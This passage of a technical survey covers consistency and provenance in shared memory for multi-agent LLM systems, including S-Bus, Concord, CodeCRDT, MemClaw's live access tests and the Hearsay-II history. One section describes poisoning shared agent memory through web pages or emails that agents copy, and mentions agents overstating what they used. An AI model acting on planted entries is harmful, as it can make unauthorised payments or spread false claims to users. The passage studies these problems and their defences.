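| Protection | What happens | Total generation time | Booking made at |
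|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent books the old date | 40 s | 40 s |
| Lock on the date | The user's change has to wait until 40 s | 40 s | 40 s |
| Check before writing | The system rejects the booking at 40 s and the agent starts again | 80 s | 80 s |
| Tag with a warning | The agent stops at 10 s and starts again | 50 s | 50 s |

The lock prevents the anomaly but still produces a booking for 14 June, which somebody has to change once the new date goes through. The other two methods book the right date. A warning saves 30 seconds of generation compared with a check at the end.

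The system has to check that 14 June is still the correct date when the agent writes. A consistent snapshot of the board would not help, because the date was correct when the agent read it.

Reading an outdated value does not always change an agent's decision. Khan tested this by giving agents the newer value and checking whether their decision changed. In a controlled task of assigning priorities to support tickets, it changed in 150 of 200 cases. In recorded sessions, it changed in all 43 cases for an agent reviewing a document, in 18 of 33 for an engineer resolving a ticket, and in none of 100 for an editor whose text did not depend on what it had read. In the recorded sessions, the agents had read an entry before another agent filled it, so they were missing information rather than using an old version of it.

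### How common it is

How often stale generation occurs depends mostly on how a system is built. Khan tested three workloads with GPT-4o, running 100 sessions of each. Stale generation occurred in every session of the workload where an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either changed it, as the design guaranteed. It occurred in 35 sessions when three agents handled a ticket in overlapping steps, and in one session when a planner finished before an executor began.

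Khan also built six workloads modelled on the public examples for LangGraph and AutoGen, another agent framework. In five of them, agents had no shared entries to edit, and the anomaly occurred in none of the 500 sessions. In the sixth, a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, and the anomaly occurred in 90 of 100 sessions.

Khan found that six of 16 common ways to arrange agents, including the blackboard, allowed one agent to read an entry while another was changing it. When agents in those six arrangements ran at the same time, stale generation occurred in every test run with each of three models, but it occurred in none of the runs of the other ten.

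These tests were designed to expose the problem. In 600 recorded runs from a public collection, Khan's detector found no stale generation, but few of those runs had agents reading and changing the same entries, and the detector could process only about half the collection. At least one case does come from software in use, a silent lost update in ByteDance's agent application deer-flow, which Khan reproduced starting from a bug report that was still open.

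Khan (2026), in *S-Bus*, gives a much higher figure, attributing 23 to 31 percent of LangGraph failures to consistency errors. Khan credits this figure to the study that produced the public collection of runs, but that study does not support the claim because LangGraph was not among the seven frameworks it covered.

### Other anomalies and what the proofs cover

Khan describes four further anomalies:

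- **Phantom tool.** An agent plans to use a tool, but someone removes the tool before the agent calls it.
- **Causal cascade.** The system undoes one agent's write but keeps another agent's result that was based on it.
- **Tool-effect reordering.** An agent requests several actions in one order and they take effect in another. A customer might receive a payment confirmation before the payment goes through, for example.
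- **Split view.** Two copies of the store differ, so two agents read different values for the same entry.

Khan presents these anomalies as adaptations of known database anomalies. A database can usually undo a transaction, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent, so a causal cascade is more serious if the second agent has already acted outside the board.

Khan arranges the protections in levels. The lowest level prevents nothing, and the second prevents stale generation. The next three add protection against causal cascades, reordering and phantom tools, in that order. Split view can occur only when the store has several copies, so Khan treats it separately.

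The paper includes 274 machine-checked proof steps, which establish that the detectors for stale generation, phantom tools and reordering each find every case that meets the definition and raise no false alarms. The detector for causal cascades also finds every case, but it can flag harmless reads, such as a read of an initial value that no agent wrote.

The proofs also show that locking prevents stale generation, as does checking everything an agent read before accepting its result. A common shortcut skips this check when an operation writes nothing, but that doesn't prevent stale generation. Three of 100 ticket sessions using the shortcut still had the anomaly, because an agent read an old ticket, wrote nothing to the store, and passed its decision directly to the next agent.

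Khan also proved protections for the higher levels, and tested the protection against causal cascades in sessions with real models. In 120 sessions, a supervisor withdrew a plan that other work depended on. A result based on the withdrawn plan survived in every session without the protection and in none with it.

These guarantees concern the order of reads and writes, and only those that the system records.

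### The call for consistency models

Khan's levels partly provide what Yu, Ni and colleagues (2026) had asked for three months earlier in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective*. They argued that agents sharing a store have the same kind of problem as processors sharing memory, and that agent systems need explicit consistency models. In a computer, a consistency model specifies when one processor's writes become visible to the others, and in what order.

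Suppose one agent writes a new report and then sets a "report ready" field to true. Under sequential consistency, a strict consistency model, every agent sees all writes in the same order, so an agent that sees "true" will also find the new report. Under a weaker consistency model, an agent might see "true" and still read the old report, unless both agents synchronise first. Developers can write correct programs for either model, but they need to know which one applies.

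Yu and colleagues separate the question of when agents see one another's writes, which also arises in computer hardware, from the question of what an agent should do when it reads conflicting or outdated entries. They expect both to be harder than in hardware because entries range from evidence to plans, nobody declares which entries depend on which, and two entries may conflict in meaning even when they are stored in different locations.

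In March 2026, Yu and colleagues wrote that shared agent memory had no formal definition of consistency. Khan's levels now provide one for much of the first part, but they do not help an agent decide which of two contradictory notes to believe, however well the system has ordered the notes.

### S-Bus: checking what an agent has read

S-Bus is a server that stores shared entries and works out for itself what each agent has read. Agents fetch entries over HTTP, the protocol that web browsers use, so the server can keep a log of the requests. A write then works as follows:

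1. Whenever an agent fetches an entry, the server records the entry's version number in that agent's log.
2. The agent generates its text and submits it, along with the version number of the entry it wants to replace.
3. The server locks the board and compares that version number, and all those in the agent's log, with the current ones.
4. If they match, it accepts the write and gives the entry a new version number. Otherwise it rejects the write, and the agent has to read again and revise its work.
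5. It releases the lock.

The lock lasts only for the comparison and the write, as it did with Hearsay-II's tags, but unlike a tag, the log gives no warning while the agent is generating.

In Khan's example, four agents are fixing a bug in Django, a framework for building websites. Two of them read version 3 of a shared database description, which specifies PostgreSQL. Another agent then changes the description to SQLite, creating version 4. When the first two submit a migration script and some tests written for PostgreSQL, S-Bus rejects both. The entries they were writing to had not changed, so a check of only those entries would have accepted both submissions.

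In one test, four agents designed a data pipeline together, each writing its own part and reading the other three. Without the check, 590 of 639 writes relied on an outdated version of another part, compared with none of 638 with the check. The agents had to retry often, as the check rejected an average of 14 to 16 writes for every 16 it accepted.

Established databases can provide the same protection. Khan compared S-Bus with PostgreSQL and Redis while many agents wrote to the same entries. Together, the three systems rejected more than 427,000 conflicting writes, and none accepted an outdated one. The advantage of S-Bus is that developers don't have to add code declaring what each agent has read.

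Khan also reports that when four agents wrote to one key without protection, some work was silently overwritten in 20 of 20 trials. But the section cited for this describes a different test, in which the agents wrote to separate entries and no conflicts occurred. A larger experiment supports the general point that unprotected writes can be lost. In 480 trials without the check, four agents each tried to make ten contributions to a shared entry, and only ten of the 40 survived. This follows from the design, since all four agents started each step from the same version and only the last write remained.

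The server's log shows what an agent fetched, which may not be what it used. In tests with coding tasks, only 26.1 percent of the entries an agent referred to in a step had been fetched in that step. Most of the rest were still in the conversation from earlier steps. Because S-Bus keeps earlier requests in the log, the log covered 99.8 percent of the entries that agents said they had used, although agents overstated their use by a third to a half. The log can't cover information that reaches an agent by another route, such as a plan inherited from another agent, and S-Bus missed all 30 changes in one of Chen and colleagues' tests for this reason.

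The log can also cause unnecessary rejections, because a change to any entry the agent fetched blocks its write, even if the agent never used that entry.

### Outdated text in the context window

S-Bus leaves the old text in the agent's context window. After a rejection, the agent may fetch the new version, but its prompt then contains both versions. If the agent only answers a question and writes nothing, S-Bus never checks it.

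*When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) addresses this problem with a program called Concord. When an agent reads part of a file, Concord records where the text came from and where it sits in the agent's prompt. When that part of the file changes, Concord finds every prompt that contains the old text. It replaces the text if the change is small, and otherwise removes it and tells the agent to read the file again.

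The researchers tested this on 40 questions that required facts from several documents. They changed a relevant fact in the files, and a program restored the true version as soon as the agent had read the false one. The agent then had outdated text in its prompt while the files contained the correct answer.

The table compares Concord with doing nothing, giving a notice that the file had changed, and using a tool that showed the agent exactly what had changed before it could answer. In the last row, the files were correct from the start.

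| Method | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 20 of 40 | 15 of 40 | 24 of 40 | 1.56 million |
| Notice of a change | 26 of 40 | 23 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 1.66 million |
| Tool that shows the change | 36 of 40 | 31 of 40 | 38 of 40 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 1.42 million |
| Files never changed | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.92 million |

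The notice often failed because agents ignored it. With GLM 5.2, agents that reread a file after the notice were right in 17 of 18 cases, while those that did not were right in 6 of 22. A warning like Hearsay-II's is thus less dependable when a language model must decide how to respond. Concord avoids this by changing the prompt.

Concord used 46 percent fewer tokens than the tool that showed each change. However, editing the middle of a prompt interferes with prompt caching, so the cost saving may be smaller.

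The test had one agent and one scripted change to each fact, and Concord detected only edits made through a particular tool. Concord also does not revise summaries or plans that an agent has already based on the outdated text.

### Merging without locks

Another approach is to accept every write and combine the results. CodeCRDT does this for agents that write a program together in one document. It uses a conflict-free replicated data type (CRDT), a data structure also used in collaborative text editors. Each agent edits its own copy and receives the others' edits as they happen. Every edit has an identifier that determines its place, so all copies end up with the same text regardless of the order in which the edits arrive. If two agents insert text at the same point, the document keeps both insertions.

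In *CodeCRDT* (Pugachev, 2025), one agent writes an outline with a list of tasks. Another agent claims a task by writing its name next to it, waits 50 milliseconds, and starts if its name is still there. If two agents claim the same task, a fixed rule determines whose name remains. The paper reports that updates took a median of 50 milliseconds to arrive and sometimes 200, so it seems possible for two agents to each see their own name and start the same task.

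Pugachev tested the system on six small web applications, with 50 parallel runs and 50 sequential runs for each. No merge failed in the 600 runs. Parallel runs were 21.1 percent faster than sequential runs for a noughts and crosses game, but 39.4 percent slower for a program that displayed algorithms and 13.1 percent slower overall.

A major reason was that the parallel agents wrote more code, between 82 and 189 percent more for the three complex applications. Pugachev points out that they took less time per character in five of the six tasks. This faster rate does little for a user who has to wait longer for the finished program, unless the extra code is useful. A language model rated the parallel code 25 percent higher for runtime performance and 7.7 percent lower for code quality.

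The experiment did not compare CRDTs with locks or with checks before writing. Both the parallel and the sequential runs used the same shared document.

### Separate working copies

Programmers usually avoid simultaneous edits by working in separate copies and merging them later. Version control systems such as Git compare each copy with the version they started from. If two people changed different lines, Git combines the changes. If they changed the same lines differently, it reports a conflict that someone has to resolve. Liu and colleagues describe CAID, a system that gives each LLM agent its own workspace in this way.

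If each agent works on its own copy, its unfinished work can't disrupt the others, and it can test its changes before sharing them. But agents don't see one another's progress until they merge, so two of them may write the same function, or one may build on a design that another has abandoned.

Overlaps become more likely with more agents. Suppose each agent changes five files chosen at random from a project of 100. Two agents have a 23 percent chance of changing at least one file in common. With five agents, the chance that at least two of them overlap is 94 percent. These figures are not conflict rates, because Git can merge many of these changes automatically and dividing the work sensibly reduces the overlap. Pugachev estimates conflicts at 15 to 30 percent for this way of working but gives no source.

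### When a clean merge is wrong

A merge without text conflicts can still produce a program that doesn't work. Suppose one agent changes the unit of a function's delay parameter from seconds to milliseconds. In another file, a second agent adds a call to that function and passes 30, meaning 30 seconds. Git reports no conflict because the agents edited different files, but the merged program waits 0.03 seconds instead of 30.

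CRDTs have the same limitation. CodeCRDT's zero merge failures mean only that every copy ended up with the same text. Pugachev inspected 60 of the runs by hand and found that some programs declared the same thing twice or used incompatible data types. The paper reports such conflicts at a rate of 5 to 10 percent overall, but also gives rates of 20 percent for simple tasks and 80 percent for complex ones. An overall rate can't be lower than the rates for both groups, so the real frequency is unclear.

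In code, tools can find many of these errors. A compiler detects duplicate declarations, and a test could detect the wrong delay. No compiler checks notes and plans written in ordinary language. If one agent writes that the project will use PostgreSQL and another writes that it will use DynamoDB, a program can keep both sentences or choose one, but it can't combine them into a decision.

Preserving every contribution can make the result worse. Khan had four agents edit one shared entry, such as a plan for an investment portfolio. A language model judged the final text contradictory in all 90 trials with S-Bus's checks, which preserved more of the agents' contributions, and in 77 of 90 trials without the checks. For instance, one agent might set the share of equities at 65 percent and the next at 60. Khan recommends that agents take turns when they have to write to the same entry.

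When each agent had its own entry, the checks made no difference to the judged quality. All 600 results were coherent, with or without them. This suggests that outdated reads did little harm on those tasks, or that the judge missed the harm. No human had checked the judge's ratings.

A language model can also merge the conflicting writes. Khan compared this with rejecting one write and having the agent try again, using 45 conflicts. Merging took a median of 4.4 seconds, against 2.4 for rejecting and retrying. When the model merged the same two texts twice, the two versions differed substantially in two-thirds of cases. Neither version is necessarily wrong, but the variation makes the method hard to test.

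### What a rejected write costs

When a program rejects an agent's write, the agent may have to generate everything again, whereas a database that rejects a transaction repeats a few milliseconds of work. The total amount of repeated work for agents depends mainly on how often the program rejects their writes.

Khan measured the overhead of the checks in 155 GPT-4o-mini sessions with different amounts of conflict. Each rejection added about as much overhead as one extra generation. When 14 percent of operations were rejected, for example, the agents used about 15 percent more tokens. With no rejections, the checks added no measurable overhead.

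In Khan's ordinary workloads, checking before each write added little overhead, increasing token use by about 8 percent in one comparison. Some of this low overhead may be misleading, because in the editor and reviewer workload the system discarded the reviewer's result in every session, and overhead stayed low partly because no agent redid the work.

Locks raised the cost of the ticket workload by about 60 percent with GPT-4o and by 124 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, they also doubled the time from 10.5 to 21.4 seconds. They made little difference in the other two workloads.

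Under heavy contention, however, locks can require agents to generate much less text than checks do. Suppose 16 agents want to change the same entry and each needs 40 seconds to generate its text. With a lock, they take turns, and the last one finishes after 640 seconds. With checks, all 16 start at once. After 40 seconds, one succeeds and 15 have to start again, then 14, and so on. The last agent also finishes after 640 seconds, but the agents have generated 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 texts instead of 16.

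Measured rejection rates are consistent with this. When agents in Khan's tests of S-Bus wrote to one shared entry, the server rejected 65 percent of attempts with four agents and 86 percent with 16. If each attempt has the same independent chance of rejection, *p*, an agent needs an average of 1/(1 − *p*) attempts, which is about three with four agents and seven with 16. S-Bus allows five attempts by default, and with 16 agents, nearly half of all writes would fail all five.

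Giving each agent its own entry avoids most of this. In a test of that arrangement, 16 agents finished in 5.5 seconds working at the same time and 99 seconds taking turns. Agents can still work from outdated versions of one another's entries, as in the data pipeline test, where nearly one write was rejected for every one accepted.

With merging, no agent has to regenerate its text when it writes, but someone has to find and repair any contradictions later, when more work may depend on them. An agent with a separate working copy can lose hours of work if its whole approach proves incompatible with what others have merged.

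A system can also reduce how much work agents repeat. Khan suggests estimating how much an outdated read matters for each role and rejecting a write only when the estimate is high. In the recorded sessions, this would have accepted the editor's writes, since its decisions never changed, while still rejecting the reviewer's. Another option is to give the agent its draft and the changed entry and ask whether the draft needs revising. This usually requires generating less text than starting again, but the agent may wrongly decide to keep the draft. For an action that nobody can undo, such as booking a flight, the program itself should still check the date immediately before booking.

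## How false entries spread and how their origin is traced

Checking the order of reads and writes cannot establish whether an entry is true. If an agent writes that a service returns UTC and nobody changes anything in the meantime, S-Bus accepts the note even if the service returns local time. The damage depends on how many agents read the note, how many build on it, and whether anyone can later trace its source.

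### Entries without authors

Hearsay-II's knowledge sources were anonymous to one another. CONCAT used each word's label, times and rating, and its developers did not have to consider which module had written the word. It built phrases from BY, which MOW had proposed, in the same way as from CITE, which VERIFY had added. Erman and colleagues wanted a general framework for coordinating independent processes, and modules whose behavior depended on which module had written an entry would have been less independent. Replacing MOW, for example, would have meant revising every module that treated MOW's words differently.

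Anonymity suited a system whose modules all came from one team. A module could be inaccurate, but none was built to deceive the others, and the only outside input was recorded speech. The developers could test each module and correct any whose ratings were too high. Other modules could therefore rely on a rating without checking which module had assigned it.

The drawback was that a module reading the board could not adjust for another module's known weaknesses. HWIM's developers adjusted for them by calibrating each module's scores against test data, which requires a record of which module produced each score.

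### A board on several machines

Lesser and Erman later ran Hearsay-II as a network of three nodes. Lesser (1991) explains in *A Retrospective View of FA/C Distributed Problem Solving* that each node was a complete Hearsay-II system and received its own stretch of the recording, with some overlap between stretches. The nodes sent one another a few high-level hypotheses, such as phrases. Each node selected its own tasks and messages, so two nodes could hold contradictory phrases for some time without either detecting the contradiction.

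Lesser and Corkill developed this into a general method in 1981, which they called "functionally accurate, cooperative", or FA/C. Nodes in an FA/C system exchange tentative results that may be wrong, whereas designers of distributed systems usually gave each machine all the data it needed to finish its part correctly by itself. FA/C nodes keep working while they wait for more results and correct errors as those results arrive, so the network can tolerate temporary inconsistency as long as it converges on an acceptable answer.

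Lesser expected this to reduce message traffic and idle time, and to keep the network useful when a sensor or processor failed. But each node had more work to do, because it had to keep alternative solutions, record what information each result was based on, and re-evaluate earlier decisions. Even with a fast connection, nodes spent computing time selecting results to send and fitting incoming ones into their own work.

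Lesser illustrates the method with two agents, A and B, that track aircraft by sound in overlapping regions, each with its own sensor. Reflections of one aircraft's sound create a ghost track, a series of signals from places where there is no aircraft. A's sensor misses the real aircraft at times 4 and 5, so A combines the real signals from times 1 to 3 with the ghost signals from times 4 to 7 and concludes that they all form one long ghost track. B detects the real aircraft from times 5 to 10 but, with only a few points, is uncertain about it.

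The agents can correct this by exchanging results:

1. A receives B's track and uses it to predict where the aircraft was earlier.
2. The prediction fits A's signals from times 1 to 3, so A assumes that its sensor missed the aircraft in between.
3. A still has to explain its signals from times 4 to 7. B's results help to confirm that those from times 5 to 7, in the overlapping region, belong to a ghost.
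4. The newly completed aircraft track gives A a source for the reflections.

A could not have solved the problem just by adopting B's answer, because B's track did not explain the ghost signals. B could help because its sensor had recorded something A's had missed. Two LLM agents that use the same model and read the same board lack this advantage unless at least one can consult another source.

Authorship also mattered more once the board was distributed. Lesser notes that interpreting a partial result may require "knowledge about the sending agent". In the example, A has good reason to take B's track seriously in places that only B's sensor covers.

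### Distraction

The three-node speech network also showed how one node's error could disrupt the others. Corkill and Lesser (1984), in *Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving Network*, describe nodes with noisy data that could not find the right answer without help. Such a node often quickly sent out a wrong answer, and nodes with better data then switched to working on it, a problem Corkill and Lesser call distraction.

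A wrong result can distract other nodes even if they all eventually reject it. Suppose a node needs 40 actions to interpret its own data, and five more to reject each wrong phrase it receives from another node. Four such phrases add 20 actions, so the node takes 50 percent longer, although its final answer contains no error.

The network had a second coordination problem. A node that had found a good solution for its own stretch could not switch to new work, so it kept producing worse alternatives. Corkill and Lesser report that the lack of suitable coordination reduced performance even with three nodes, though they don't say by how much. They expected coordination to be crucial in networks of tens or hundreds of nodes.

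*The Distributed Vehicle Monitoring Testbed* (Lesser and Corkill, 1983) presented a simulator for studying such problems under controlled conditions. It simulated networks that track vehicles by sound, in which each node was a system like Hearsay-II. Researchers could vary the errors in the simulated data, how nodes chose their work and the quality of the communication channels, then measure progress. This let them give one node poor data and observe the effect on the rest.

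The testbed let researchers give each node a role in an overall organisation, an approach that Corkill and Lesser (1983) had applied to such networks in *The Use of Meta-Level Control for Coordination in a Distributed Problem Solving*. Settings specified how important it was for a node to produce certain kinds of hypotheses, and to send them to or accept them from particular nodes. Another setting determined how a node ranked other nodes' requests against its own goals. Researchers could therefore reduce the influence of a node with a poor sensor without judging its messages one by one. Because such settings can become wrong when conditions change, Corkill and Lesser also planned a component to diagnose unsuitable settings and faulty hardware.

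A network can also restrict what nodes send. Castillo Hern's *On distributed artificial intelligence* describes a policy Durfee tested, in which a node sent only hypotheses it could not improve by itself. Nodes sent fewer messages but tended to hold results back too long, so the policy also needed a time limit. It might not have stopped the noisy node in the speech network, because a node without the data to correct its answer may be unable to improve it and would then send it.

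Castillo Hern, following Durfee and Lesser, lists possible goals of cooperation, two of which also bear on distraction. Agents can increase the variety of solutions by forming their own without too much influence from the others. They can also make results more credible by rederiving one another's, possibly by different methods. Rederiving a result takes extra computation, but both practices make it less likely that every node will follow the same false lead.

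### How an error multiplies among LLM agents

An LLM agent can distract others in the same way, by posting a plausible but wrong diagnosis that they spend time investigating. The others may also act on the diagnosis, as agents did on outdated plans in Chen and colleagues' workflows. Checks made when an entry is written stop only some errors, and even PatchBoard accepted many of the false claims that its developers inserted as a test. Agents may also adopt a false answer just because several others have given it.

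A simple model shows what the spread of an error depends on. Suppose *n* agents read each false entry, and each reader has a probability *p* of writing a new false entry based on it. One false entry then leads to an average of *R* = *n* × *p* more in the next round. After *t* rounds, the expected total, including the original, is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … + *R*ᵗ.

The values in the table are illustrative.

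| Readers per entry | Chance that a reader builds on it | *R* | False entries after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 1.5 | 20.8 |
| 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 15% | 0.75 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 15% | 0.45 | 1.8 |

Cutting the number of readers from five to three reduces the total by more than three-quarters, because the reduction applies again in every round. If *R* is above 1, the errors keep multiplying until the agents run out of work or someone intervenes, while below 1 they die out on their own. The model assumes that *n* and *p* stay constant and that nobody removes an entry.

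Giving fewer agents access to each entry lowers *n*, and checking entries before using them lowers *p*. But limiting access also keeps useful entries from agents that need them, and it may exclude the one agent with the evidence to correct a mistake, as B did for A.

An attacker can also plant a false entry, and does not need direct access to the board if an agent copies a claim from outside text, such as a web page or an email. Ding and colleagues point out that such an entry can come from one ordinary interaction and take effect long after the attacker's session has ended. Inspecting the current request does not help, because the harmful text is already in the store.

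The harm also depends on the kind of entry. Ding and colleagues distinguish evidence, preferences, policies, skills and commitments an agent is expected to carry out. An agent may weigh false evidence against other evidence, but it may follow a false policy without question. A stored preference can silently determine a setting in a later tool call. Ding and colleagues recommend recording what permits an entry to influence an action, separately from who wrote it and who may read it. An agent could then use a claim from a web page as background without being allowed to make a payment because of it.

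### MemClaw and its four failure modes

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes MemClaw, a commercial memory service from Caura.ai, and identifies four ways shared memory can fail.

| Failure mode | Example |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised leakage | A customer-support agent retrieves billing notes meant only for finance agents |
| Stale propagation | One agent updates a shipping address, but another keeps retrieving the old one |
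| Contradiction persistence | Two incompatible preferences of the same user both remain available |
| Provenance collapse | An agent retrieves a fact with no record of its writer, source or time |

The list omits authorised agents that write false entries, but several of the protections still help contain those entries.

In MemClaw, a tenant is a customer's account, and a fleet is a group of agents within it. Each memory records its tenant, fleet, writer, content, status and visibility, along with links to any memories it replaces. The writer can also state a fact as a subject, a property and a value, such as a billing service, its region and Frankfurt.

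When an agent uses its own access key, the service identifies the agent from the key and discards any name supplied with the request, so the agent cannot pose as another. Each agent has a trust level. At level 0 it can only read, at level 1 it can write within its own fleet, at level 2 it can read other fleets' memories, and at level 3 it can write to them.

In the general design, retrieval has five steps:

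1. Find memories with a similar meaning to the query.
2. Remove those the agent may not see.
3. Resolve conflicts between older and newer versions.
4. Attach information about each memory's origin.
5. Rank the results and deliver them.

Margalit and colleagues state the access rule formally. If *w* is a memory with visibility *s*, and *r* is the set of results that agent *a* receives, then

*w* ∈ *r* ⇒ auth(*a*, *s*, *G*),

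where auth is true only if the policy *G* entitles the agent to see memories with that visibility. The rule has to hold on every route to a memory, so a correct filter on searches is not enough if an agent can fetch the same memory directly by its identifier.

### What the live tests found

Margalit and colleagues tested the running service, which is their own product, on 30 May 2026 with their tool ArgusFleet. They used one tenant and did not compare the service with another system, but they published the records of the test runs and reported several faults.

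| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Chains of derived memories that the tool could reconstruct | 50 of 50 |
| Searches by agents in the same fleet that found a new fact | 117 of 120 |
| Searches by agents in other fleets that found it | 0 of 80 |
| Searches for secrets that should have failed but succeeded | 72 of 164 |
| Contradictions resolved when the service accepted both writes | 90 of 90 |
| Writes accepted in the contradiction test | 194 of 400 |

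#### Leaks

For the test with secrets, the researchers created four fleets of six agents. One agent in each fleet wrote a secret for the whole fleet and another for itself. Each of the 24 agents then searched for all eight secrets, making 192 searches, of which 28 should have succeeded and 164 should have failed. The searches used a key for the whole tenant and relied on a filter to limit the results to one fleet. They returned 72 secrets they should not have and missed four they should have found.

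Margalit and colleagues describe the filter as partly effective and attribute the misses to the ranking of results. A simpler pattern would also produce exactly the reported totals, if search had returned every fleet secret to everyone and no private secret to anyone, even its owner. Eighteen outsiders searched for each of the four fleet secrets, which accounts for 72 of the forbidden searches, and the four owners' searches for their private secrets account for four of the permitted ones. In that case the fault would be systematic, and repeating a search would not change the result. They do not explain why the other test, with 80 searches from outside the fleet, found no leaks.

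A clearer fault was that an agent at trust level 1 could fetch another fleet's memory directly, which should have required level 2. The service identified the agent correctly but checked only whether the memory belonged to the same tenant. The company fixed this the next day. In a new test, the service refused all 36 attempts by level-1 agents to read other fleets' memories and allowed all 36 by level-2 agents.

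#### Delays

In a separate test of eight new facts, each appeared in the first search after the write, typically within 0.83 seconds, because the service finished its processing before confirming the write. Confirmation typically took 1.8 seconds, but when many agents wrote at once, the slowest 1 percent of writes took more than 19 seconds. In an earlier version of the test, the tool waited tens of seconds before searching, which made facts seem to take that long to become visible.

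#### Corrections turned away as duplicates

The contradiction test used pairs of writes that gave different values for the same property of the same subject. When the service accepted both writes, it marked the older one as outdated and linked the newer one to it within about six seconds. This worked only for properties that the service treats as having a single value.

Most of the writes never reached the check for contradictions. The memory service first rejects any write that closely resembles an existing memory, and it checks only accepted writes for contradictions. It can therefore reject a correction as a duplicate. For example, if the false entry "The service runs in Frankfurt" is already stored, the memory service can reject "The service runs in Dublin" because the two sentences are almost the same, which leaves the false entry uncorrected.

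The service rejected 206 of the 400 writes. Repetitive wording in the test caused some of these rejections, but Margalit and colleagues do not report how many. They propose checking structured facts for contradictions before checking for duplicates, or requiring a closer match before rejecting them as duplicates.

Accepting both writes can also leave the wrong value in place. In these tests, the newer value replaced the older one, and the service had no independent evidence about which was right. If the later writer is mistaken, the service marks a true memory as outdated.

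#### Chains of origin

Each chain in the provenance test had four memories about an operational incident: an observation, a hypothesis, a remedy and a check on the remedy. Each memory after the first linked to the one it was based on. The tool started from the last memory and followed the links back, taking about 0.3 seconds per step. It found every memory and the correct writer each time.

Earlier runs lost some chains because the service accepts only ten writes a second. When it rejected a write partway through a chain, the rest of the chain was never written. The researchers avoided this by limiting their tool to eight writes a second. A team of agents would need a similar limit, or a way to retry a rejected write before continuing.

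The test does not show that real agents would record the right links, because ArgusFleet already had the structure of each chain and supplied the link with every write. An LLM agent might omit a source or name the wrong one, and the service would store whatever link it received.

Moving a memory may also obscure its origin. An agent at trust level 3 can transfer a memory to another agent, and the researchers checked that the memory's agent field then contained the new holder's name. The provenance test used the same field to identify who wrote a memory. After a transfer, this would give the wrong writer, so the service would have to store the original writer's name elsewhere.

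### Using provenance

Provenance is the record of who wrote an entry, when, and from what evidence. Its most direct use is to trace a false entry back to its source. Suppose several notes on a board give the wrong end date for a supplier's contract. Their provenance may lead back to one agent that misread a table, and the developers can then correct that agent's instructions as well as the notes. They can also trace provenance forward from the false entry to find the conclusions that depend on it.

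Provenance also makes it possible to quarantine suspect entries, hiding them while someone checks them. Suppose an agent has written 60 entries since a faulty update, and other agents have based another 90 on them. A program can hide all 150 at once, even before anyone knows which are false. If only 20 are false, the agents lose 130 good entries until the check is finished, so hiding entries is better than deleting them. Quarantine also can't recall a message that an agent has already sent.

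A third use is to discount copies. If six notes give the same contract date, a program can follow their links to check whether all six come from one email. If they do, they count as one piece of evidence.

Having a program make these calculations may be safer than printing the author's name beside each entry and letting the model decide how much it matters, because even meaningless group labels swayed the models Soffer and colleagues tested.

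The writer's name is also not enough when a reliable agent copies from an unreliable source. The record correctly names a trusted agent as the writer, but the claim came from a stranger's web page. The architecture of Margalit and colleagues therefore also stores the source system and how the entry was derived. They cite two related designs, CaMeL and Fides. CaMeL attaches information about origin and permissions to each value and checks it when an agent calls a tool. Fides labels data by confidentiality and integrity and enforces rules based on those labels. Such rules let a program block a payment that depends on an untrusted page, however convincing the page is to the model.

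Such a rule can also block a payment based on a page that happens to be right, because an entry's origin does not determine whether it is true. A complete and accurate record might show that an agent wrote "the service returns UTC" on 3 March after reading the official documentation. If the documentation is out of date, the entry is still false. A reader can use the record to trace the entry to the documentation, but to check the entry, someone has to call the service and compare the time it returns with a clock.

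## When a shared board beats simpler designs

HARPY, the Carnegie-Mellon program without a blackboard, did better than its direct competitor, Hearsay-II, on the same questions with the same vocabulary and grammar. Both systems used the same programs to divide the recording into segments but worked quite differently after that.

### The comparison that Hearsay-II lost

HARPY's developers combined its knowledge of language before the program heard any speech. Erman and colleagues describe how a compiler did this:

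1. It turned the grammar into a network of words, in which each path was a sentence.
2. It replaced each word with a graph of the ways people might pronounce it.
3. Wherever two words met, it applied rules for how neighbouring sounds change each other.

For the 1,011-word vocabulary, this took 13 hours of computing and produced a single network of 15,000 nodes, each standing for a speech sound. To recognise a sentence, HARPY looked for the path whose sounds best matched the recording. It dropped paths that scored too far below the best, so it typically had to match only about 3 percent of the nodes. HARPY needed no scheduler, and no module had to search for another module's results.

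In the table, a semantic error is a request that the system misunderstood.

| | HARPY | Hearsay-II, September 1976 | Hearsay-II, end of 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test sentences | 184 | 22 | 23 |
| Speakers | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Semantic errors | 5% | 9% | 9% |
| Million instructions per second of speech | 28 | 85 | 60 |

Erman and colleagues call the two systems' results directly comparable because both used the same task and test data, but HARPY's figure evidently covers many more sentences. Hearsay-II's 9 percent error rate is two mistakes in 22 sentences. A system with a true error rate of 5 percent would make at least two mistakes in a test of that size about 30 percent of the time, so this test alone does not establish that HARPY was more accurate. The difference in computation is much clearer, even with Hearsay-II's later figure.

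A larger test also favours HARPY. Reddy's *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* reports that Hearsay-II misunderstood 16 percent of about 100 training sentences when it used HARPY's grammar, and 26 percent with a more complex grammar. Hearsay-II ran 2 to 20 times slower than HARPY.

Erman and colleagues give three explanations for HARPY's higher accuracy. Each step took so little computation that HARPY could keep following a path with several poorly matching sounds, while Hearsay-II had to abandon such phrases sooner and sometimes lost the right one. HARPY also had better rules for the sounds where two words meet. Finally, it had been tested and tuned far more. This was easier because test runs took little computation and the developers had settled HARPY's structure earlier, whereas Hearsay-II's modules changed drastically just before the programme ended.

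Only part of this counts against the blackboard. HARPY had its rules for word boundaries through an accident of the two projects' histories, and Hearsay-II could have used them too. Reddy later thought that even Hearsay-I, the much simpler predecessor, could have met the programme's targets if its developers had known as much about speech sounds as they did by the end. But the speed of the compiled network was an advantage of HARPY's design, and it helped with tuning as well as search.

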